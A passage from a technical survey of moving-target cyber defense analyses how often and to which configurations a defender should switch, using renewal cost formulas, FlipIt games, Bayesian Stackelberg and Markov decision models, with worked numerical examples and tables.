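$$L + \frac{m - La}{\tau},$$

which rises with $\tau$ if $m$ is less than $La$. The defender should switch just before the attack would succeed or, if $m$ is more than $La$, never. Between those two cases, the interval does not depend on the cost of a switch or of a compromise at all.

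If every attack takes exactly 40 hours, this schedule costs 100 an hour, compared with 412 for the schedule used when attack times are exponential with the same mean. The difference of 312 comes from not knowing when the attack will succeed. Planning for a fixed time is also risky, because the 40-hour schedule costs 225 an hour if attacks actually take 35 hours and 468 if attack times are exponential.

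Detecting break-ins can replace knowing the attack time in advance. Suppose attack times are exponentially distributed, but the defender notices each break-in at once and switches only then. A cycle lasts 40 hours on average and includes one switch, so the cost is again 100 an hour. If the defender takes $d$ hours to notice, the cost is $(4{,}000 + 1{,}000d)/(40+d)$, which is below the best fixed schedule's 412 when $d$ is less than about 21 hours. A monitoring system that reliably finds intruders within half a day would therefore do better than that schedule, assuming the system is free and raises no false alarms.

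### Evicting an attacker and erasing progress

A switch can evict an attacker who is already in the system and erase the progress of one who is still trying to get in. With exponential attack times, the whole benefit comes from eviction, because there is no progress to erase.

This matters when the attacker does all the harm at the moment of success, for example by copying a customer database. Evicting the attacker afterwards does not get the data back. The defender then cares about the average time until the first success, $T$. The attacker spends $\min(\xi,\tau)$ hours on the first interval and, if the attack has not succeeded by the end, faces the same expected time again. So $T = E[\min(\xi,\tau)] + P(\xi > \tau)\,T$, which gives

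$$T = \frac{E[\min(\xi,\tau)]}{P(\xi \le \tau)}.$$

For exponential attack times, the numerator is $(1-e^{-\mu\tau})/\mu$ and the denominator is $1-e^{-\mu\tau}$, so their ratio is $1/\mu$ for any interval. In the example, the database lasts 40 hours on average whether the defender switches every hour or never, so all the money spent on switching is wasted.

Real attacks often have several steps. *FlipThem*, which models a contest over several resources, gives the example of an attacker who has to break a password and exploit a software flaw on the way to full control of a system. Suppose an attack has four stages, each with an exponential time averaging 10 hours, and a switch sends the attacker back to the first stage. The total still averages 40 hours, but the attacker now has progress to lose. The chance of completing all four stages within $\tau$ hours is

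$$P(\xi \le \tau) = 1 - e^{-y}\left(1 + y + \frac{y^2}{2} + \frac{y^3}{6}\right), \qquad y = \tau/10.$$

With a 20-hour interval, the attacker has a 14.3 percent chance of succeeding in each interval. The attacker spends an average of 19.2 hours on each interval, so the first success takes about 135 hours on average.

| Interval | Mean time to first success, one exponential stage | Mean time to first success, four stages |
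|---|---|---|
| No switching | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80 hours | 40 hours | 41 hours |
| 40 hours | 40 hours | 57 hours |
| 20 hours | 40 hours | 135 hours |
| 10 hours | 40 hours | 524 hours |
| 5 hours | 40 hours | 2,850 hours |

Whether switching will delay a theft therefore depends on the spread of attack times as well as their average. The four-byte key in the previous section, which an attacker could find one byte at a time, is an extreme case of the same effect.

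When losses continue for as long as the attacker stays, the number of stages in the attack has little effect on the best time between switches but a large effect on the cost. The table compares three kinds of attack that each take 40 hours on average, using the same costs as before.

| Attack time | Best interval | Cost per hour | Mean time to first success at that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential stage | 21.3 hours | 412 | 40 hours |
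| Four exponential stages | 24.3 hours | 228 | 100 hours |
| Exactly 40 hours | Just under 40 hours | 100 | The attack never succeeds |

Switching can also help the attacker succeed sooner. Suppose half of all configurations take 4 hours to break and the other half take 76, and the defender picks each configuration at random. Without switching, the attacker again needs 40 hours on average. If the defender switches every 10 hours, the attacker meets a weak configuration in half the intervals and gets in after 14 hours on average. Every switch away from a strong configuration gives the attacker another chance at a weak one, which is one reason to let the interval depend on the configuration.

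Jones and colleagues separate the two benefits by giving the defender two moves. A *take* evicts the attacker but leaves any unfinished attack running. A *morph* also cancels the unfinished attack and removes what the attacker has learned, so it represents a moving-target defense. The attacker is slow against an unfamiliar system, then faster from the first success until the next morph. Both attack times are exponentially distributed in most of the analysis, so canceling an unfinished attack does not slow the attacker. A morph is more useful than a take mainly because it makes an experienced attacker slow again.

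In this game, the defender aims to make attacking unprofitable at the lowest cost. In one example, a take costs 1 and a morph costs 3, where 1 is the value of controlling the system for one time unit. An experienced attacker needs 10 time units on average. If an inexperienced one needs 100, the defender should use only morphs, one every 42.7 time units, and keeps 93 percent of the system's value after costs. If an inexperienced attacker needs only 20, the defender should use only takes, one every 5.5 time units, and keeps 82 percent.

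Jones and colleagues searched for cases in which mixing the two moves did better than using one alone and found none. Over a large range of costs and attack rates, morphs gave no benefit. The best policy often jumped from no morphs to as many as possible, although the change was more gradual when attack costs were very low. They conclude that practical advice would need models fitted to real scenarios and data. Defenders can still learn from the comparison that a low-cost reset to a clean copy may be better than a high-cost change of configuration, even when both evict the attacker.

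### FlipIt and the attacker's choice of rate

In the models so far, the attacker attacks after every switch, regardless of cost. In *FlipIt: The Game of "Stealthy Takeover"* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), the attacker decides how often to attack and whether to attack at all. The attacker and defender compete for control of a resource such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any time by paying for a move. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving.

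In FlipIt, each player's payoff is the share of time they are in control minus their average move cost per unit of time. Move costs are measured in time, so a switch that costs 4,000 when control is worth 1,000 an hour has a move cost of 4 hours. The main difference from the models above is that attacks succeed instantly.

In the simplest version, both players move periodically, each starting at a random point in the cycle. Let the defender move $r_D$ times an hour at a cost of $k_D$ and the attacker $r_A$ times an hour at a cost of $k_A$. Suppose the defender moves at least as often. The attacker then moves in a fraction $r_A/r_D$ of the defender's intervals and holds the resource for half of each such interval on average. The payoffs are

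$$\text{defender: } 1 - \frac{r_A}{2r_D} - k_D r_D, \qquad \text{attacker: } r_A\left(\frac{1}{2r_D} - k_A\right).$$

An attack gains the attacker $1/(2r_D)$ hours on average and costs $k_A$. If the defender moves more often than $1/(2k_A)$, an attack costs more than it gains on average, so the attacker's best response is not to attack. If the defender moves less often, the attacker gains by attacking more often. In a Nash equilibrium, the defender therefore moves at $r_D = 1/(2k_A)$. This rate is best for the defender only if the attacker moves at $r_A = k_D/(2k_A^2)$. This equilibrium applies when the defender's moves cost less than the attacker's. If the attacker's moves cost less, their roles are reversed.

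For example, suppose a move costs the defender 1 hour and the attacker 1.5 hours. The defender then moves every 3 hours and the attacker every 4.5. The attacker controls the resource a third of the time, but its moves cost as much as it gains, so its payoff is zero. The defender's payoff is a third. The player with the more expensive moves always has a payoff of zero in this equilibrium.

The defender can do better by announcing a rate in advance, as in the Stackelberg games described earlier. If the defender commits to moving slightly more often than every 3 hours, the attacker stops attacking and the defender's payoff rises to almost two thirds. The defender spends about the same on moves but no longer shares control of the resource. Van Dijk and colleagues show that driving the attacker out is the defender's best choice if an attack costs at least 0.54 times as much as a defensive move.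 If attacks are cheaper, the defender does better to move rarely and accept a small payoff.

Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, apply this reasoning to an organization with 10,000 cryptographic keys. They assume that stealing all the keys costs an attacker $10,000 and that each stolen key then earns the attacker $4 a year, so the attack takes three months to pay for itself. If the organization replaces its keys more often than every three months, a rational attacker will not attack, even one who can strike right after each replacement. At $1 per replacement, this costs about $4 per key per year, compared with an assumed loss of $200 a year for each key an attacker holds.

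This method depends on the attacker's finances rather than the defender's losses. It works well in the example because the attacker gains only a fiftieth of what the defender loses. An attacker who has a political motive, or who values the keys more than the defender thinks, would keep attacking.

### Does the schedule have to be unpredictable?

If the defender in FlipIt moves on a fixed schedule, an attacker who finds out when the defender last moved can predict every later move, attack immediately after each one and control the resource almost all the time. The defender can prevent this only by moving so often that controlling the resource for a full interval is worth less than $k_A$, the attacker's cost per move. That takes a rate above $1/k_A$, twice the rate needed against an attacker who doesn't know the schedule.

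The attacker doesn't need to know the period in advance. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to train a player with no prior information about its opponent. Against a periodic opponent, the player learned to move right after each of the opponent's moves.

The defender can remove this advantage by drawing each interval from an exponential distribution. The time since the last move then reveals nothing about the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best response is to move at regular intervals or not at all. If the defender moves at rate $\lambda$, the attacker's best interval $\delta$ solves

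$$1 - e^{-\lambda\delta}(1+\lambda\delta) = \lambda k_A.$$

This is the equation for the defender's best switching interval with the roles reversed. In both cases, one side makes costly moves at regular intervals, and the other takes the resource back after an exponentially distributed time. The attacker gives up when $\lambda$ reaches $1/k_A$, just as a defender should stop switching when $m/L$ reaches the mean attack time.

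Bowers and colleagues use this result to criticize the common rule that employees must change their passwords every 90 days. They assume that a reset costs $17 and that control of the account is worth $2 a day. An attacker who learns the schedule can hold the account almost permanently. With random resets, the outcome depends on what a stolen password costs the attacker. If it costs $20 or more, the defender can drive the attacker out; at $20, this takes a reset every 10 days on average. At $4, the defender does best by resetting every 289 days on average, while the attacker steals the password again every 35 days and holds the account most of the time.

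The danger of a known schedule comes from assuming that an attack takes no time. If every attack starts after a switch and takes a random time, an attacker who knows the schedule cannot use it to get in sooner. Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2020), in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, study such a model, in which the attacker sees every defensive move and the defender sees none of the attacks. They prove that periodic defense is a best response to an attacker whose waiting times are independent draws from one distribution, and that such an attack is a best response to periodic defense.

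Regular intervals are better in that setting because each extra hour in an interval is less likely to be clean than the one before. If one of two equal intervals is lengthened by an hour and the other is shortened by an hour, the longer one gains less clean time than the shorter one loses. In the 40-hour example, where unpredictability has no benefit, the best exponential schedule switches every 18.5 hours on average and costs 532 an hour, 29 percent more than the regular schedule's 412.

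A predictable schedule becomes a problem again if a switch evicts the attacker without erasing their progress. In an example from Jones and colleagues, applied here to a 40-hour interval, an attack takes exactly 30 hours and continues through a switch. An attacker who starts right after a switch controls the system for the last 10 hours of each interval. One who waits slightly more than 10 hours before starting gets in just after the next switch and keeps control for nearly 40 hours. The attacker then holds the system about half the time instead of a quarter, with half as many attacks. If the switch canceled the attack, waiting would gain the attacker nothing. Jones and colleagues also prove that waiting does not help when an attack is most likely to succeed early and steadily less likely to succeed later, as with exponential attack times.

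An attacker may also prepare exploits for several configurations. When the defender switches to one of those configurations, the attack takes almost no time, which is close to the situation in FlipIt. The defender should then randomize the timing or, better, find a switch that makes the prepared exploits useless.

A defender who isn't sure which case applies can add a random delay to a fixed minimum wait. Van Dijk and colleagues simulated this schedule against an attacker who learns when the defender last moved, and found that it raised the defender's payoff by 15 to 140 percent over purely exponential timing. They leave open whether another schedule would do better.

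### Insiders and learned timing

*BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds a third player to periodic FlipIt: an insider who leaks or steals part of whatever the defender controls. The insider may be malicious, careless or paid by the attacker. The defender knows only the probability of each type, which makes this a Bayesian game.

The equilibria have explicit formulas. If the insider takes a share $\gamma$ of the resource, the defender's payoff is

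$$1 - \gamma - \frac{k_D}{k_A}$$

when this is positive, and zero otherwise. In the equilibria with a positive payoff, the defender moves more often than the attacker. With an insider who takes three quarters of the resource, an attack has to cost more than four times as much as a defensive move before the defender gains anything. Without an insider, it only has to cost more than one defensive move.

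When a malicious insider weighs the value of stealing against its cost, the defender may gain if its own moves are more expensive. The defender then controls the resource for less of the time, so the insider has less to steal and may stop. A careless or bribed insider does not react this way. Jiao and colleagues also find ranges of costs in which a strategy based on the probabilities does better than one designed for a single kind of insider. All these results assume periodic play and instant takeovers, so they do not cover an attacker who learns the schedule and strikes right after each move.

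Sun and colleagues replace the formulas with learning. In their Stackelberg-FlipIt game, the defender acts first in each time step and the attacker responds. The network counts as threatened or damaged when the attack frequency, the system load and the time real addresses are exposed pass thresholds that the defender knows and the attacker has to discover by trial and error. A *belief factor* represents the attacker's current estimate of these thresholds. The defender tries to guess this estimate and to switch before it becomes accurate. Both sides learn when to act from rewards that combine security, performance and cost.

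One simulation tested learned timing on a network of 400 machines that changed their addresses to avoid 50 to 200 scanners. Without address changes, the scanners found nearly every machine within 100 to 300 seconds. With learned timing, more than half the machines were still undiscovered at the end. To keep the same share of machines undiscovered, the method needed fewer address changes than three earlier methods.

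This suggests that a defender who can observe an attack should use that information rather than a fixed timer, as in the detection example above. The evidence comes only from simulated scanning, and the researchers chose the weights on security, performance and cost by hand. A defender with different priorities would have to set new weights and retrain the system, whereas the cost-rate formula needs only new values for $m$, $L$ and the attack times.

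## Choosing the next configuration when switches cost different amounts

The timing formulas assumed that every switch costs the same and that every configuration is equally hard to attack. Neither is true of the web service with two languages and two databases. Moving from Python to PHP mostly means sending traffic to another server, while moving from MySQL to PostgreSQL means converting and copying the data. Choosing the next configuration for such a system is easier if the interval is fixed. The defender then makes one choice per turn, either switching to another configuration or keeping the current one.

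### One probability for each configuration

Sengupta and colleagues extended the Bayesian Stackelberg game to include switching costs in 2017. The defender assigns a probability $p_j$ to each configuration and draws from the same distribution every turn. An attacker of type $l$, whom the defender expects with probability $\pi_l$, knows these probabilities and picks the attack $a_l$ with the highest expected payoff. If that attack costs the defender $D_{a_l,j}$ when configuration $j$ is running, the defender minimizes

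$$\sum_l \pi_l \sum_j p_j D_{a_l,j} \;+\; \alpha \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, p_j\, m_{ij}.$$

The first term is the expected loss from attacks. In the second, $m_{ij}$ is the cost of switching from $i$ to $j$, and $p_i p_j$ is the chance of drawing $i$ in one turn and $j$ in the next. The weight $\alpha$ reflects how much the defender cares about switching costs relative to security. Vadlamudi and colleagues suggest that a bank would choose a low $\alpha$.

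The system administrators of a working prototype set the switching costs on a scale from 0 to 10. Keeping the current configuration has a cost of 0, and a switch between two configurations has the same cost in either direction.

| What changes | Switch | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | Between PHP and Python, with either database | 2 |
| Database only | Between MySQL and PostgreSQL, under Python | 5 |
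| Database only | Between MySQL and PostgreSQL, under PHP | 6 |
| Both | Between Python with MySQL and PHP with PostgreSQL | 9 |
| Both | Between PHP with MySQL and Python with PostgreSQL | 10 |

The attacks come from entries in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) between January 2013 and August 2016. The attacker is one of three types. A "script kiddie", with probability 0.15, has 34 attacks on PHP and MySQL. A database hacker, with probability 0.35, has 269 attacks on the two database systems. A mainstream hacker, with probability 0.5, has 48 attacks on Python, PHP and MySQL. Each type can also choose not to attack. The defender's loss from an attack is the NVD impact score for that vulnerability, and the attacker's gain is its base score, which combines impact with ease of exploitation. Both scores only roughly approximate real gains and losses.

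The best mix never runs MySQL and splits its time equally between the two PostgreSQL configurations. It gives the defender −3.25 from attacks, against −5 for the uniform random policy. Its average switching cost is also lower, at 1 per turn against 4.25, so it remains the best mix for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Much of its advantage comes from avoiding MySQL, for which the attackers have their strongest attacks. Its switches change only the language, so they would not stop an attacker with a working PostgreSQL exploit.

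The mix is robust to some errors in the attacker probabilities. Sengupta and colleagues varied each probability from zero to twice its assumed value and compared the defender's payoff with the best possible for the true probabilities. The average shortfall was 6 percent for the computed mix and 88 percent for the uniform policy. Errors in the probability of the database hacker or the mainstream hacker had no effect on the computed mix. Underestimating the probability of the script kiddie caused the largest shortfall, up to 235 percent.

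Repairing vulnerabilities can help about as much as choosing a better mix. With $\alpha = 0.2$, fixing the single most harmful vulnerability improves the defender's total by about one point, to −2.44, and fixing the best pair brings it to −1.97. Finding the best pair took the program seven hours because it had to try every pair among 287 vulnerabilities. The defender cannot reliably find that pair faster by choosing one repair at a time, because the best single repair is not always part of the best pair.

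### An error in the computed costs

Sengupta and colleagues also raised the cost of changing language under PostgreSQL from 2 to 10. Their program kept the two PostgreSQL configurations up to $\alpha = 0.3$, chose the uniform policy from 0.4 to 1.2, and moved toward the MySQL configurations, which have the lowest switching cost between them, at higher weights.

The uniform policy is not optimal at any weight, because its average switching cost is 5.25 per turn, while the PostgreSQL pair averages 5 and also loses less to attacks. The mistake arises because the program replaces the products $p_i p_j$, which make the problem hard to solve, with approximate values. The published results fit an approximation that gives the system no chance of drawing the same configuration twice in a row. Under that approximation, the PostgreSQL pair appears to have a switching cost of 10 per turn and the uniform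 policy 5.5, and the uniform policy overtakes the pair at $\alpha = 0.39$, exactly where the program's answer changes.

Li and colleagues also reran the model with a cost for refreshing a configuration in place. Raising that cost from 0 to 6 did not change the program's estimate of the defender's total cost. They attribute this to the same approximation. A defender who uses an approximate solver should therefore recompute the exact cost of the solver's answer and compare it with the costs of a few simple alternatives.

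With several attacker types, finding the best commitment is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) proposes avoiding this calculation by using zero-determinant strategies, which fix a linear relationship between the two sides' expected payoffs whatever the attacker does. The paper proves that the best of these strategies performs as well as the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

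### Why the current configuration matters

Even an exact solver would leave a limitation in the 2017 model. The term $p_i p_j$ is correct only if the defender ignores the current configuration when drawing the next one. Suppose the defender wants to spend a quarter of the time in each of the four configurations. Independent draws cost 4.25 per turn at the original prices. The defender could instead arrange the configurations in a loop:

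PHP with MySQL → Python with MySQL → Python with PostgreSQL → PHP with PostgreSQL → PHP with MySQL.

The four moves cost 2, 5, 2 and 6. If the defender tosses a coin each turn to stay or take the next step, the system still spends a quarter of its time in each configuration, but switching costs only 1.875 per turn. However, an attacker who knows the previous configuration now has two possibilities to consider instead of four. The 2017 model cannot capture this trade-off because both rules give the configurations the same four probabilities.

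Sengupta and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest solving the game again each turn, given the current configuration. This correctly accounts for the cost of the next switch but leaves out the defender's cost of later switching away from the new configuration.

The harm from ignoring the current configuration varies widely. *Repeated Games with Switching Costs* (Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva, 2021) studies zero-sum games in which only one player incurs switching costs. In one example, that player has four options arranged in a loop and can stay or move one step forward for free. A player who uses these free moves does as well as if all switching were free, while one who draws each option independently of the current one always incurs some switching costs.

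They also prove a limit on how much worse an independent draw can be. If switching from $i$ to $j$ costs the same as switching back, the best independent draw achieves at least half the saving of the best rule, measured from the worst possible cost. The difference in cost can be far smaller. When three hiding places have losses of 1, 2 and 3 and all switches cost the same, it is at most 0.018, on a total cost close to 1.

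With only two options for each side, it is zero. This last result does not apply to the two-database game at the start, where one side's gain is not the other's loss. In that game, switching slowly worked better than drawing each configuration independently when switching costs were high.

The web-service results are weaker evidence for taking the current configuration into account than they first appear. Li and colleagues compared a rule that depends on the current configuration with the 2017 program, keeping the interval fixed. They used the altered switching costs and added 2 to each, including the cost of staying. Their rule had substantially lower costs at higher values of $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 1.6, it moved the system to PHP with PostgreSQL and kept it there. But a defender who assigns probability one to that configuration from the start has the same long-run average cost.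 An exact solver for the 2017 model could therefore have matched the rule in this range, so the gap comes from solving that model approximately.

### Transition probabilities as the strategy

In *A Stackelberg Game and Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2017), the defender commits to a table of transition probabilities instead of a single list. The entry $p_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from configuration $i$ to configuration $j$, so each row gives the probabilities for the next move from one current configuration. Staying in the same configuration has no switching cost, and some switches may be impossible.

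The attacker knows the whole table and always learns the previous configuration, even after a failed attack. Each turn, the attacker chooses one configuration to attack and succeeds only if the system is running it. All configurations are equally valuable, and attacks take no time. The attacker's best choice is therefore the most likely next configuration. If one successful attack costs the defender 1, the expected cost of a turn that begins in $i$ is

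$$\max_j p_{ij} + \sum_j p_{ij}\, m_{ij}.$$

Concentrating on cheap switches lowers the second term but raises the first, because it makes the defender easier to predict.

Since the move also determines which switches will be available next, the defender faces a Markov decision process. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the lowest total cost from each configuration satisfies

$$V(i) = \min_{p_i} \Big[ \max_j p_{ij} + \sum_j p_{ij}\,\big(m_{ij} + \gamma V(j)\big) \Big].$$

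*Value iteration* solves this by starting with $V = 0$ everywhere, computing the right side for each configuration, using the results as the new $V$, and repeating until the values settle. Each round requires the best mix for every row. Searching a grid of probabilities would take far too long with many configurations, but the best mix has a simple form.

### Equal shares for the cheapest continuations

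Let $\theta_j = m_{ij} + \gamma V(j)$ be the full cost of moving to $j$, including all later costs. Feng and colleagues prove that the best row gives probability $1/k$ to each of the $k$ lowest-cost options and zero to the rest.

The reason is easiest to see by first fixing the largest probability $q$ that the defender will allow. The attacker's chance of success is then $q$, and the defender can only reduce the remaining cost. The cheapest way to do this is to give probability $q$ to the cheapest option, $q$ to the next, and so on, until less than $q$ remains. While the number of full shares stays at $k$, the total cost is

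$$q + q(\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_k) + (1-kq)\,\theta_{k+1}.$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so its lowest point is at one end of the range, where all the options in use have equal shares. With $k$ options, the cost is

$$\frac{1 + \theta_1 + \dots + \theta_k}{k}.$$

Adding an option reduces this figure if the option's full cost is below it. The defender therefore starts with the lowest-cost option and keeps adding the next one as long as its $\theta$ is no higher than the current cost.

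Feng and colleagues give switching costs for a mobile app. The app has four working configurations because Objective-C runs only on iOS, Java only on Android, and JavaScript on both.

| From / to | Objective-C, iOS | JavaScript, iOS | JavaScript, Android | Java, Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-C, iOS | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | impossible |
| JavaScript, iOS | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| JavaScript, Android | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
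| Java, Android | impossible | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the second row in the first round, when $V$ is still zero, staying has a cost of 1 because the attacker is certain to succeed. Moving to JavaScript on Android has $\theta = 0.6$, which is below 1, so the defender adds it and the cost falls to $(1 + 0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8$. Objective-C has $\theta = 0.7$, which is below 0.8, and adding it lowers the cost to 0.77. Java has $\theta = 1.6$, which is above 0.77, so the defender leaves it out. For a defender looking one turn ahead, the best choice is to stay, move to Android or move to Objective-C with a one-third chance each.

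Counting later rounds changes this answer because switching away from Objective-C has a high cost. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the values converge to the figures below. The full cost of moving to Objective-C rises to 1.55, just above the 1.51 that the defender can achieve without it. The last column is for a defender who picks uniformly at random from all next configurations.

| Current configuration | Best next configurations, with equal probability | Total cost, best rule | Total cost, uniform |
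|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-C, iOS | Stay; JavaScript on iOS | 1.70 | 2.05 |
| JavaScript, iOS | Stay; JavaScript on Android | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| JavaScript, Android | Stay; JavaScript on iOS; Java | 1.34 | 1.73 |
| Java, Android | Stay; JavaScript on Android | 1.38 | 1.77 |

A defender who never switches has a total cost of $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. The uniform policy has a higher total cost when the system starts in Objective-C. Under the best rule, a system that leaves Objective-C never returns to it, so the app needs only three of its four configurations in the long run.

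A larger example from Feng and colleagues has ten configurations and the same discount factor. From configuration 5, the best rule may move to configuration 2, which costs 0.39 to reach, but never to configuration 7, which costs only 0.30. The expected cost from configuration 7 onward is 1.52, against 0.86 from configuration 2. Adding the discounted future cost to the switching cost gives a total of 1.06 for configuration 7 and 0.82 for configuration 2.

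Equal shares also appear without discounting. In one example by Tsodikovich and colleagues, a player has three equally valuable options, with switching costs in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. When costs are low, the player uses each option a third of the time. As costs rise, the player first drops the most expensive switch, then stops using the third option and splits the time equally between the other two. Between these changes, the best rule stays the same as costs rise. Tsodikovich and colleagues prove that this holds for all games of this kind, so a defender who knows roughly how switching costs compare with losses can often find the exact best rule.

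### When every switch costs the same

The model has an explicit solution if each configuration has $K$ alternatives and every switch costs the same amount $m$. All configurations then have the same value $V$. Staying has a full cost of $\gamma V$ and each alternative has $m + \gamma V$. A defender who always stays has a cost of $1 + \gamma V$, so the first alternative is worth adding only if $m \le 1$. If it is, the others are worth adding too, and the defender gives each of the $K+1$ options the same probability. This gives

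$$V = \frac{1 + Km}{K+1} + \gamma V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{1+Km}{(1-\gamma)(1+K)}.$$

If $m$ is greater than 1, the defender should never switch, and the total cost is $1/(1-\gamma)$. This threshold does not depend on the discount factor or the number of alternatives, because a switch can prevent at most one successful attack in the turn and so is worth no more than the loss from that attack.

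Below the threshold, more alternatives always help, but by less and less. The table uses $m = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

| Alternatives | Attacker's chance per turn | Switching cost per turn | Cost per turn | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.495 | 0.505 | 1.01 |

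With three alternatives, the defender gets three quarters of the greatest possible saving. Adding more helps little because switching accounts for most of the cost. With nine alternatives, adding a tenth saves less than 0.005 per turn, while cutting the switching cost from 0.5 to 0.4 saves 0.09. With one alternative, adding a second saves 0.083, while the same cut in switching cost saves 0.05. Feng and colleagues therefore advise defenders with few alternatives to add more and those with many to reduce the switching cost.

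The total number of configurations does not appear in the formula because the attacker knows the system's previous configuration, so only the configurations the system can reach from there in one move add uncertainty. With the same cost parameters, a system with eight configurations, each of which can switch to two others, has a total cost of 1.33, while a system with four configurations that can all reach each other has a total cost of 1.25.

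### Random networks and a tempting shortcut

In real systems, some configurations usually have more alternatives than others, so Feng and colleagues simulated random networks in which each possible switch was available with a fixed probability. They first used 128 configurations and a switching cost of 0.5. The defender's cost fell steeply as the first few alternatives were added and then leveled off, as in the formula. Random networks always did worse than regular ones with the same average number of alternatives, especially when that number was small, because having few alternatives raises the cost more than having many lowers it.

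They then kept the average at eight alternatives and found almost identical costs for networks of 40, 200 and 1,000 configurations. The calculation was quick. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the values were nearly stable after eight rounds, though a larger discount factor required more.

Another set of simulations compared the best rule with two simpler ones on 100 random networks of 50 configurations each, with switching costs that varied by switch. One was the uniform random policy, and the other, meant as an improvement, made the probability of each switch inversely proportional to its cost. The best rule did significantly better than both, and its advantage grew as switching costs rose. The inverse-cost rule sometimes did worse than the uniform policy.

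A one-turn example shows how this can happen. Suppose the defender can stay for free or switch to one of three other configurations, at a cost of 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Under the cost-weighted rule, the defender stays a quarter of the time and divides the rest among the three switches in the ratio 10 to 2 to 1.

| Rule | Attacker's chance | Switching cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-weighted | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
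| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Best for one turn | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The cost-weighted rule reduces switching costs but chooses the lowest-cost switch so often that the attacker guesses right more than half the time. The best rule excludes the highest-cost option and chooses the other three equally often.

### Unequal configurations and slower attacks

Using every configuration equally often is best only if a successful attack does the same harm in each. If the three hiding places have losses of 1, 2 and 3 and switching is free, an attacker facing the uniform policy always tries the third place and gains $3 \times 1/3 = 1$ on average. The defender could do just as well by always using the first hiding place. The best mix uses probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which make each guess worth 6/11 to the attacker. Switching nearly halves the loss here only because the defender favors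 the places where an attack does less harm.

The rule for choosing options needs only a small change to allow for this. Li and Zheng (2019), in *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense*, replace the attacker's gain of 1 with $w_j$, the expected time for which the attacker controls configuration $j$ after guessing correctly. Apart from a small minimum probability that they require for every switch, the best row gives each option in use a probability proportional to $1/w_j$. The cost of using a given set of options becomes

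$$\frac{1 + \sum_j \theta_j/w_j}{\sum_j 1/w_j},$$

and the defender again adds options in order of $\theta$ as long as the next one is no more expensive than the current cost. Setting every $w_j$ to 1 gives back the rule for equal shares. The same formula works for differences in the harm done, if $w_j$ includes the loss rate.

Differences in how hard configurations are to break can matter as much as differences in value. Suppose each turn lasts 20 hours, the loss rate is 1 per hour, and every turn begins with a clean system, even if the configuration stays the same. One configuration takes 40 hours to break on average and another takes 10, both with exponentially distributed attack times. An attacker who guesses correctly controls the first for an average of 4.3 hours and the second for 11.4. If switching costs the same as restoring the same configuration, the defender's options compare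 as follows.

| Rule | Attacker's average control per turn |
|---|---|
| Always run the weaker configuration | 11.4 hours |
| Choose each with probability one half | 5.7 hours |
| Always run the stronger configuration | 4.3 hours |
| Run the stronger one 73 percent of the time | 3.1 hours |

A defender who switches uniformly between them would do better to remove the weaker configuration. It is useful only as an occasional surprise.

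Assuming instant attacks also makes switching look more valuable than it is. If attacks were instant, a correct guess would give the attacker the full 20 hours, and the defender should accept a switch that costs up to 20 hours' losses more than restoring the same configuration. When every configuration takes 40 hours to break on average, that threshold falls to 4.3 hours' losses, because most attacks would fail within the turn anyway. Feng and colleagues treat staying as free, which favors staying too much if an intruder remains in the system until someone cleans it.

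Their assumption that the attacker always learns the previous configuration is the worst case for the defender. An attacker with less information would find it harder to predict a system that rarely moves, and configurations several moves away would add uncertainty. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (Datar and Dujardin, 2025) instead uses a partially observable stochastic game, a Markov game in which the players do not see the full state. This model is more realistic when the attacker's reconnaissance is slow or unreliable, but the simple rule of equal shares depends on the attacker knowing the previous configuration exactly.

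## Choosing the interval and the next configuration together

A defender who fixes the interval before choosing the configurations can get both wrong. The system in the earlier example loses 1,000 an hour while compromised, withstands attack for 40 hours on average and costs 4,000 to restore to a clean copy. With one configuration, the best plan was to restore it every 21.3 hours, at a total cost of 412 an hour. Suppose the defender adds a second configuration that is just as hard to break but needs a different exploit, and the attacker picks one exploit at the start of each interval and keeps to it.

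If the defender chooses the configuration for each interval by tossing a fair coin, the attacker picks the wrong exploit half the time. This lowers the average cost as much as halving the loss rate would, so the defender can wait longer between switches. When the toss leaves the configuration unchanged, the defender still pays 4,000 to restore it. In the next table, one defender keeps the 21.3-hour interval and then decides whether to use the coin, while the other makes both choices together.

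| Cost of switching to the other configuration | Cost per hour, interval fixed at 21.3 hours | Cost per hour, both chosen together | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 300 | 281 | 33 hours |
| 8,000 | 394 | 333 | 44 hours |
| 12,000 | 412 (never switches) | 374 | 55 hours |
| 16,000 | 412 (never switches) | 407 | 67 hours |
| 20,000 | 412 (never switches) | 412 (never switches) | 21.3 hours |

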